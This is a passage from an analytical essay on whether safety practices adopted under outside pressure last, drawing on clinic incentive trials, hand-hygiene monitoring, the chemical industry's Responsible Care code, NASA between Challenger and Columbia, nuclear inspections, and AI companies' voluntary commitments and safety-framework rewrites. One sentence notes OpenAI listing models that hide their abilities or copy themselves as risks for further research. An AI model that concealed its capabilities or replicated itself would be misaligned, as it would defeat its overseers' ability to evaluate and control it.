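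Testing fell from 20.2% to 11.7% within two years at clinics that lost the payments, and from 20.6% to 14.3% at clinics that kept them. After adjustment, the two declines differed by only 0.9 points, which could easily have been chance. Removing the reports and visits had a clearer effect, an additional fall of 2.6 points. The payments came to only about AU$820 a year per clinic, much less than British practices earned from their targets, so the trial doesn't show that doctors ignore money.

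Testing fell even at clinics that kept the whole program, including the payments. Hocking and colleagues suggest that testing had never become a normal part of the work, or that staff who knew about the program had left. Without these clinics for comparison, readers could easily have blamed the loss of payments for a decline that would mostly have happened anyway. Similarly, if an AI company cuts its testing shortly after a lawsuit ends, observers could easily blame the end of the lawsuit for a cut that would mostly have happened anyway.

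Other research suggests that the benefits of support can outlast those of payments. Morales and colleagues describe a trial on alcohol screening that paid some doctors for twelve weeks and gave others training and support. Nine months later, only the training still had a benefit. They also cite three studies in which care held up after payments ended, and in all three the payments had been part of a broader improvement program.

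### Hand washing with and without a monitor

Hospital staff often clean their hands fewer than half the times they should. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2015) reports a study of this problem in 71 units at 42 hospitals. Staff wore electronic badges that recorded whether they used a soap or sanitizer dispenser when they entered a patient's room. The data covered three and a half years and more than 20 million occasions for hand cleaning. The units adopted the badges at different times, which let the researchers separate the effect of monitoring from general trends.

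Hand washing rose sharply after hospital staff began wearing monitoring badges and kept improving for nearly two years, then slowly declined. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that by the third year dispenser use had fallen back to its level in the first month of monitoring. That was still well above the level before the badges, and the researchers calculated that losing the whole gain would take ten years of decline. But the decline began without any obvious change in motive, since staff still wore the badges and the hospitals were watching as closely as before.

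Some units stopped using the badges but continued to count dispenser use. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) gives average compliance at these hospitals as about 46% before monitoring, 55% during it and 44% afterward, which is slightly below the starting level.

The small additional drop is the least certain part of the result, though it has attracted the most attention. It rests on only nine units according to Staats and colleagues, or twelve according to RFID Journal. These units typically stopped monitoring after about a year, when their budgets ran out, and a hospital that lets this happen may already have lost interest in hand washing. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suggested that fear of penalties had replaced the staff's own motivation, but said they lacked the data to examine the psychology, according to Washington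 University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Staff may also have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared.

Monitoring helped most in units where staff had already washed their hands more often, which Staats and colleagues interpret as a sign of stronger social norms. The British payments, by contrast, produced the largest gains where performance had been low. Perhaps a record of missed hand washing matters more to people whose colleagues would disapprove of it. But the hand-washing study measured this difference during monitoring, so it doesn't show that strong norms keep a practice going once monitoring ends.

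*The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance*, a smaller study, helps separate the effect of being watched from the effect of hearing the results. Hidden cameras recorded staff in an intensive care unit before, during and after a period when a nurse openly observed them. Compliance rose from 41.5% to about 64% under observation, then fell back to 42%, no worse than before, once the nurse left. Adding immediate feedback from the nurse made almost no difference.

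*Hand hygiene compliance of healthcare workers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) tracked 72 doctors and nurses in a surgical department who remained under electronic monitoring after managers stopped holding meetings to present the results. Compliance fell from 58% to 46%, and then to 34% during the pandemic, when one would have expected more hand washing. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed. But the result fits the Australian trial, where losing the reports and visits did more harm than losing the money. A company that keeps collecting test results after its managers stop discussing them might see a similar decline.

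### A penalty that left its mark

Ending a penalty doesn't necessarily restore the earlier behavior. In Haifa, parents kept arriving late after day-care centers abolished their fine for lateness.

Gneezy and Rustichini counted late pickups for only four weeks after the fine ended, so parents may have become more punctual later. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up with the same design, explains that the original data contained only a weekly average for each center. Such averages can't show whether many parents were now late occasionally or a few were late almost every day. In the first case, the fine had probably changed what parents in general thought acceptable, while in the second it may just have taught a few parents that nothing serious would happen to them if they were late.

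### From clinics to companies

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI companies. A medical practice repeats the same tasks with hundreds or thousands of patients, so its performance on a target can fall through many small omissions that nobody decided on. A frontier AI company releases far fewer models, and an evaluation is usually skipped only if someone decides to skip it, a decision they may have to defend. Gradual forgetting is therefore probably less of a danger, but each omission matters more.

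British practices are mostly small businesses that doctors own, so they resemble companies more than the hospital nurses do. But a practice can stop recording lifestyle advice with almost no consequences, because hardly anyone outside will notice, while an AI company that abandons a published promise can expect criticism from the press and its own staff. On the other hand, an AI company can lose customers to a rival that skips safety tests, whereas few patients are likely to leave a practice for one that skips foot checks. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

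Treatments held up well after rewards were removed, perhaps because a patient who already takes a drug tends to continue, while someone has to make time for a foot check every year. A filter built into a company's product is like the drug, and a thorough evaluation of each new model is like the foot check. This suggests that evaluations will erode sooner than deployment restrictions when a motive weakens. The comparison fails where a restriction reduces sales, because the company then gains by removing it, whereas a doctor gains nothing by stopping a patient's aspirin.

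In the British clinics, record-keeping seems to have declined faster than care, because the health service had been paying for entries in the record. Counting those entries therefore overstated the decline in care. An AI company that mainly wants to protect its reputation has the opposite incentive, to keep its reports and cut the testing behind them. If it did so, counting reports would understate the decline in testing.

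Researchers could see what happened in Scotland because the health service kept collecting data for three years after it stopped paying. In England the central database did not track the dropped targets, so Kontopantelis and colleagues had to reconstruct performance on them from patients' records. Outsiders usually have no such records for AI companies.

In an interview about the English study, *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, one of the researchers proposed that health services withdraw payments at random to isolate the effect of removing them. An AI company that pays bonuses for safety testing could similarly end them for half of its teams, chosen at random, and have outsiders compare the quality of the tests a year later. This method wouldn't work for a motive such as fear of lawsuits, which nobody can assign at random.

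## What do older industries show about safety adopted under pressure?

AI companies adopted their safety practices too recently for anyone to know how they will fare over decades. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators and NASA adopted theirs long ago, each after an accident that alarmed the public. They then had to maintain them as public attention moved elsewhere and, in NASA's case, as money ran short.

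### A code for an unpopular industry

In 1984 a leak of poisonous gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak also hurt American chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body in the United States, adopted a code called Responsible Care and required every member to accept it. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that citizens and officials considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

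The code contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to waste. It prescribed activities rather than results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but decided for itself how much and how, and King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could have been enough. Members graded their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote, and antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

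American factories must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so King and Lenox could check whether the code worked. They used reports from 3,606 chemical plants from 1987, before the code began, to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

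The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, so they had the most to gain from advice. But none of King and Lenox's four calculations gave any sign that the code had helped. In two of them, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. In the other two, which compared each company or plant with itself over time, there was no significant difference. Those two depend on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so they could easily miss a real effect.

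Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Members improved at about the same pace after 1990 as before, while non-members improved faster than they had, so the members' reductions alone don't show that the code worked. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox thought the industry had progressed mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. King and Lenox suggest that the code may even have done more to improve non-members than members, by drawing attention to the non-members.

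They also explain why a company might join and then do little. A member accused of damaging the environment could point to the code as proof that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders found it harder to tell careful members from careless ones. Adopting the code could therefore weaken a company's motive to follow it.

Comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies chose whether to join. Those that expected to have trouble reducing their pollution may have joined to get help, and their slow progress would then be weak evidence against the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to get around this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. They used data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. An earlier draft of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*,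 gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the program without directly changing how much that plant pollutes.

On this basis, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The method assumes that a company's plants are unconnected, so it fails if a cleaner process developed in New Jersey also makes it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found an increase in only some of its calculations. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

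Membership did appear to reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Perhaps members followed the parts of the code that served their own interests. An explosion can wreck a company's plant and put the whole industry back in the news, while routine emissions rarely do either. An AI company could similarly keep the tests that protect its own product from embarrassing failures and neglect tests for harms that would fall mostly on other people.

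### What outside certification changed

By the end of the 1990s, chemical industry leaders were publicly admitting that the results had been disappointing. In 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle, the industry told its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a security program with outside verification. From 2005, it required members to obtain third-party certification, something like what critics had asked for. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report according to which his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the program.

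But two studies that looked for an effect of certification didn't find one. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement. The emissions result is harder to dismiss because emissions are easier to measure.

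This may be because auditors check whether a company has a management system, with the right procedures, staff and records. If the company sets its own targets within that system, as it did under the original code, it can pass the audit without emitting any less. Similarly, a developer whose frontier safety framework promises only to "evaluate" models could pass an outside audit without making them any safer.

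Responsible Care was still running as a formal program two decades after its launch, with more members and more demanding paperwork. But there is little evidence that its code ever changed what members did about pollution, so it is hard to say that the practice eroded.

### Promises to the regulator

Regulators can also monitor a company's conduct directly. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA can reduce or waive some penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to policing themselves in future. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which companies kept such promises, using a sample of industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

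Facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, companies that began to police themselves only after the EPA threatened to punish them did not improve their compliance. Short argues that this is because coercion turns a question of honesty into a game of cat and mouse, and that self-regulation can't last without some "motivation to just do the right thing".

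This resembles Haifa, where a fine seems to have changed how parents thought about arriving late. But a simpler explanation is that the threatened companies were already reluctant to comply. Regulators tend to threaten companies that have given them cause, and a company that comes forward unprompted may have cared about compliance all along. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor compliance record were much less likely to keep their promises.

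Under either explanation, a promise that a company made under threat is a poor sign that the practice will last. But which explanation is right matters a great deal to a regulator deciding whether to make threats, because only Short's account implies that the same company would have behaved better under a gentler approach.

Penalties still seem to matter. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement, and James Salzman, a law professor and former corporate environmental manager, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that there was plenty of evidence that "big sticks lead to better compliance". Companies probably take surveillance seriously partly because it could lead to a penalty. Surveillance of competitors may also help because a company that keeps its promises then has less reason to fear that a rival is saving money by breaking its own.

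Short suggests that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". In AI, activists could monitor deployment restrictions more easily than evaluations, which take place inside the company.

### NASA between two accidents

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission blamed a faulty seal and the managers who had treated its known problems as an acceptable risk. NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster and fly again. It also moved control of the shuttle program from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington and set up a central safety office.

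NASA left out an important part of the reform from the start. The commission wanted the safety office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA did not give it that authority. Each space flight center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director. This account comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), written after a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth that year, killing another seven astronauts.

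The reforms came under pressure less than three years after flights resumed. In early 1991 NASA set a goal of cutting the shuttle budget by 3 to 5% a year for five years. The Board attributes this goal to a perception that NASA had overreacted to the commission and that its many layers of safety inspections had become bloated and costly. By 1994 operating costs had fallen by 21%, and the number of NASA employees working on the shuttle had dropped from 4,031 to 2,959.

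An outside review in 1994 found that NASA had made its early cuts to the shuttle program mainly by working more efficiently, with little effect on the substance of the program. But the cuts continued. The end of the Cold War had removed the main political reason for human space flight, and NASA wanted to build a space station without a larger budget. Over about a decade, the shuttle program lost 40% of its purchasing power, while NASA as a whole lost 13%. Headquarters staff working on the shuttle fell from 120 in 1993 to 12 in 2003.

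In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended much less NASA oversight. It also wanted to cut back the safety organization "without reducing safety". NASA's safety advisory panel replied that this smacked of complacency. NASA still handed much of the work to a private contractor, including some safety inspections its employees had done.

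In February 1996 NASA also returned control of the shuttle program to Houston, where it had been before Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program at headquarters, objected that the agency had used the post-Challenger arrangement for ten years without a mishap and had no reason to go back. He lost the argument and resigned. O'Connor saw that good record as evidence that the reforms worked, while Kraft's committee saw it as evidence that the shuttle no longer needed so much supervision.

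Shuttles completed 87 flights between the Challenger accident and Columbia's last flight, but that record was quite compatible with a risk high enough to kill another crew eventually. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment cited estimates that the shuttle would survive between 97 and 99% of its flights. With a 99% chance of surviving each flight, the chance of surviving 87 in a row is about 42%, and with a 98% chance it is about 17%.

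During Columbia's last launch, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles before, and managers had gradually stopped regarding it as a serious danger, which looks like another case of the normalization of deviance. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing but never got them. The Board found that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, although NASA's usual rule was to require proof that it was safe. The commission on Challenger had criticized the same reversal 17 years earlier.

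Safety staff attended the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the foam, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes them as "present but passive". The most senior safety official consulted about getting images left the decision to the program's managers. NASA still had a safety office, representatives and reviews, but its safety staff had stopped challenging decisions. The Board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed".

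The Board offers two explanations, which call for different remedies. One is that NASA had too little money for its ambitions and cut safety to make up the difference. The other is that its culture, formed during the years of the Moon landings, resisted any change that outsiders imposed. NASA recognized by early 2000 that the staff cuts had gone too far and began hiring again. Safety staff were still passive three years later, which suggests money alone would not have been enough, though three years may be too short to rebuild a workforce.

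Investigators who start from a crash will also find the decisions that led to it more obviously wrong than they seemed beforehand. The safety panel's warning and O'Connor's objection avoid this problem because both date from years before the accident. According to Warwick, an aviation journalist, the Board had no confidence that NASA could fly the shuttle safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone, and it recommended an independent engineering authority.

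### Why nuclear inspections lasted

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It still sends teams to inspect its members' plants. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The title refers to how an accident at one plant could turn the public against all the companies.

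Chemical companies were in a similar position after Bhopal, so shared exposure can't be the whole explanation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves. Each company therefore has a reason to want the others to behave well, but is also tempted to leave the expensive part to them.

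King and Lenox add that the chemical companies mainly shared a reputation. A trade association can protect a reputation by improving the industry's image without necessarily improving its conduct. Publicity helps less against a reactor accident, so nuclear companies had more reason to care about what happened inside one another's plants.

King and Lenox draw on Rees for three other differences. There were fewer nuclear companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice shown the Commission its assessment of a plant. The Commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown. A company that ignored INPO's inspectors therefore risked losing the income from a reactor, while a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care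 could expect only an offer of help.

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out what its members do. The later history of Responsible Care suggests that an outside check is not enough if its result has few consequences. At NASA, the safety staff were informed but not independent, because they reported to the managers of the centers whose work they were supposed to question. The Clean Air Act cases are also consistent with King and Lenox's conclusion, since facilities watched closely by a regulator with legal powers tended to keep their promises.

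This pattern rests on a handful of cases that people chose to study because they already knew the outcomes. Accident boards, for example, are appointed after accidents, so they miss agencies that kept their reforms and avoided one. The evidence is also uneven. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with hundreds of companies outside it, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every company usually adopts such a program at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. Nuclear plants might have become safer without INPO, through better equipment or stricter regulation, and Rees's favorable verdict can't rule this out. King himself says in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that "we don't know enough about how self-regulation is sustained".

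Like the nuclear companies, frontier AI companies are few in number, and a disaster at one would probably bring suspicion and regulation on the rest. But they compete much harder than electric utilities did, and they have no equivalent of INPO's inspectors, who can enter a competitor's plant and report what they find to a regulator with the power to close it.

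## Did AI companies keep their promises to test and safeguard their models?

Outsiders have had no inspectors to send in, so they have had to judge whether AI companies kept their promises mostly from what the companies publish. These documents show quite well how the promises have changed, but less well what staff do.

### What the White House asked for

In July 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to try to provoke dangerous behavior in their models before release (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such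 as cancer and climate change. In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign.

The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company slightly behind the leaders had promised very little. That September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their exact wording. Four researchers looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 judgments, and the group settled the rest.

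The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple, which had signed less than six months earlier, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding people who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, or that they tested for every kind of risk on the list. The highest average was 92%, for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no such models and mostly passed by default.

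A zero meant only that the researchers found no public evidence, and just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies can also have good reason to keep security details private, since they might help a thief. The poor result on rewards for finding flaws is stronger evidence of inaction, because such rewards work only if people know about them. A company with no visible program probably had no effective one.

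All sixteen companies reported what their models could do. The researchers attribute this to market forces, since such reports also advertise the product. This fits the rule that companies keep the practices that benefit them commercially. In 2024, a reporter for MIT Technology Review questioned the original seven companies and also found more progress on red-teaming and labeling than on sharing information.

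The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the first seven already worked in ways that matched the commitments. The AI companies with the least to change may therefore have signed first, unlike in the chemical industry, where the dirtier companies joined Responsible Care. So the first seven's higher scores don't show that the commitments changed anything.

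### After the administration changed

In January 2025 a new administration took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. It did not cancel the companies' commitments, but the officials who had promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" were gone. The White House scores end three weeks before the change of administration, so they provide only a baseline. Testing whether the commitments lasted would require scoring the same companies again on the same 30 indicators.

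OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lists six products for which the company had published safety findings. Four of them (Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5) had come out since the inauguration. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its strictest safeguards so far. At these two companies, publishing test results and restricting dangerous uses both continued for at least the first few months after the change of government.

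OpenAI may have kept up its publications while cutting back the testing behind them. Reports that same spring said it had cut testing from months to days. But the reported cause was competition, so this is weak evidence about the effect of losing federal pressure. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, but this didn't break a promise to the White House, because xAI had never signed one.

Companies also had to satisfy other governments, as the European Union and several American states were writing their own rules. Federal pressure then returned in September 2026, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism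 and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

For about twenty months, the federal government therefore gave companies little reason to keep their safety practices, though a company that expected this to change had reason to continue them. The accord includes outside audits, unlike the 2023 commitments, which the White House created no way to check.

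### How companies rewrote their frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies also promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. Twelve did, but Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Inflection was also one of the first seven companies to make commitments at the White House.

A company can easily publish a framework that contains little. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a standard they call aspirational. The median score was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision on each point from all twelve would have scored 54%.

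| Company | Evidence of keeping White House commitments, end of 2024 | Strength of framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% |

The two columns measure different things, so OpenAI's scores don't show that it kept most of one promise and a third of another. Anthropic's 34% is for the version of its framework before the February 2026 rewrite. Low framework scores often reflect promises too vague to break, so they aren't evidence that a company broke its promises. Every company scored below 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept.

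Two of the companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both weakened their wording. In February 2025 xAI wrote that it "would" take various steps, but by August it wrote that it "may" take many of them. For example, a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases became a statement that xAI "may notify" them.

Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. In version 2.0, it said it would update a model's safety case, the argument that the model is safe enough, as it learned more from red-teaming. It now says it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. One threshold had concerned AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The new version refers only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three councils that oversaw decisions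 with a mention of an "appropriate governance function". But its framework was the only one of the twelve to cover all four risk areas that Stelling and colleagues looked for, including manipulation, which most of the others left out.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision is harder to judge. The company decided to track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. The risks it chose to track under these criteria were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It put nuclear and radiological risks on a list for further research, along with models that hide their abilities or copy themselves.

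OpenAI also said it would handle persuasion, whose removal from the framework drew press attention, through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The company therefore continued to guard against manipulation, but the framework no longer required it to test a new model for persuasive ability before release. This outcome is much like what the medical studies might lead one to expect. Stelling and colleagues add that OpenAI did not explain why the risks it left out failed its five criteria.

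Stelling and colleagues caution that these are all changes to public documents, and that practice may not have changed. Some of the old wording may also have been a mistake. If a company doesn't publish a log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or merely given itself more leeway.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its reasons when it gave up the best-known promise of this kind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly promised not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Many readers took this to mean the company would stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

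Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund use the footnotes to trace how it widened. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward an imminent global catastrophe. In the second, it might do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also make the case to the US government for regulation. So by October 2024 the pledge depended on what ordinary competitors did, although few people outside the company seem to have noticed.

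Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the pledge. It also turned the strictest future security standard, protecting model weights from theft by governments, into a recommendation for the whole industry. The company still committed to keeping at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors did. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

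The main additions were Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are overall and why it is continuing. The reports also cover unreleased models that the company thinks pose significant extra risk. Outside review is required only if Anthropic has redacted much of the report and the model could do roughly the work of a large, top-tier research team. Anthropic grades itself on the roadmap's goals but does not treat them as binding.

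Anthropic attributed the rewrite to ambiguous thresholds, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. The ambiguity was clearest in biology. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that it was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

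To illustrate how little one company could do alone, Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which considers Security Level 5 on its scale "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, the standard that Anthropic moved into its recommendations was Level 4. RAND's assessment of Level 5 shows that security becomes very hard near the top of the scale, but Level 4 may still have been achievable.

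Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favorably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would let competitors get ahead. It could keep the pledge but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that each model added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge openly and publish more about the risks. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse, and that the company would be "grading its own homework".

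Critics accused Anthropic of betraying the trust of people who had relied on the pledge, for example when deciding where to work. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. The exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards in certain circumstances, is only a partial defense because the company didn't invoke it. Instead, Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had to show that those circumstances existed. If a company can rewrite a promise before having to keep it, the promise protects others only to the extent that rewriting it would hurt the company. Anthropic lost some trust, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent the change.

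The revisions since then have been smaller. In version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request an outside review of a Risk Report and required the trust to approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists further changes to the threshold for automated AI research and to the rules on removing text from reports.

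Anthropic has also met some of its non-binding goals. One was to build an internal method that could defeat its own filters at least as well as everyone in its reward program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it did this in October 2026, almost three months early. Setting a non-binding goal can evidently lead a company to do the work, although Anthropic chose goals it thought it could achieve and judged the result itself.

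### Can one company hold back alone?

Anthropic defends the rewrite largely by pointing to competition. It argues that the danger to the world comes from all frontier companies together, so if the most careful one stopped while the others continued, companies that take fewer precautions would still build dangerous models. The careful company would also lose the money, staff and influence it could have used to make AI safer.

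The effect of a pause would have depended largely on how competitors reacted. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible warning and might have pushed others to act together. Competitors could also have seen it as a chance to overtake the company that paused. They would probably be more likely to follow a company that could show outsiders a clear danger than one with ambiguous test results, and Anthropic says its results were ambiguous.

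The argument also depends on the company being safer than its competitors and staying that way. But a company is safer only because of the precautions it takes, so the more of them it drops to keep up, the less it matters whether it or a competitor is in the lead.

Google DeepMind may now justify a release partly by how little risk it adds to what competitors have already created. Every other company can make the same argument, and Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards decline across companies. As a hypothetical example, suppose each company allows itself to raise the total risk by 10% because it considers that a small addition. After ten such releases, the total risk would be about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10).

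OpenAI's version of the clause has stronger limits. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards more protective, presumably meaning more protective than the competitor's. If every company followed this last condition, the others could still weaken their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful company's, but not below it.

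Williams and Freund argue that if the real problem is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. They say it could also have made commitments that hardly affect its competitive position, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level.

Anthropic's record suggests that acting first can be worthwhile. The company says it introduced its current safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies later built similar filters against biological weapons. The argument that acting first is futile is therefore much stronger for very expensive measures than for affordable ones.

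In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes one way safety practices spread. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but doubts the strategy behind it, because Anthropic has most influence when it leads and so must also race toward more powerful AI. Its competitors may then copy the racing along with the safety. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards far too low to make this worthwhile. He also suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

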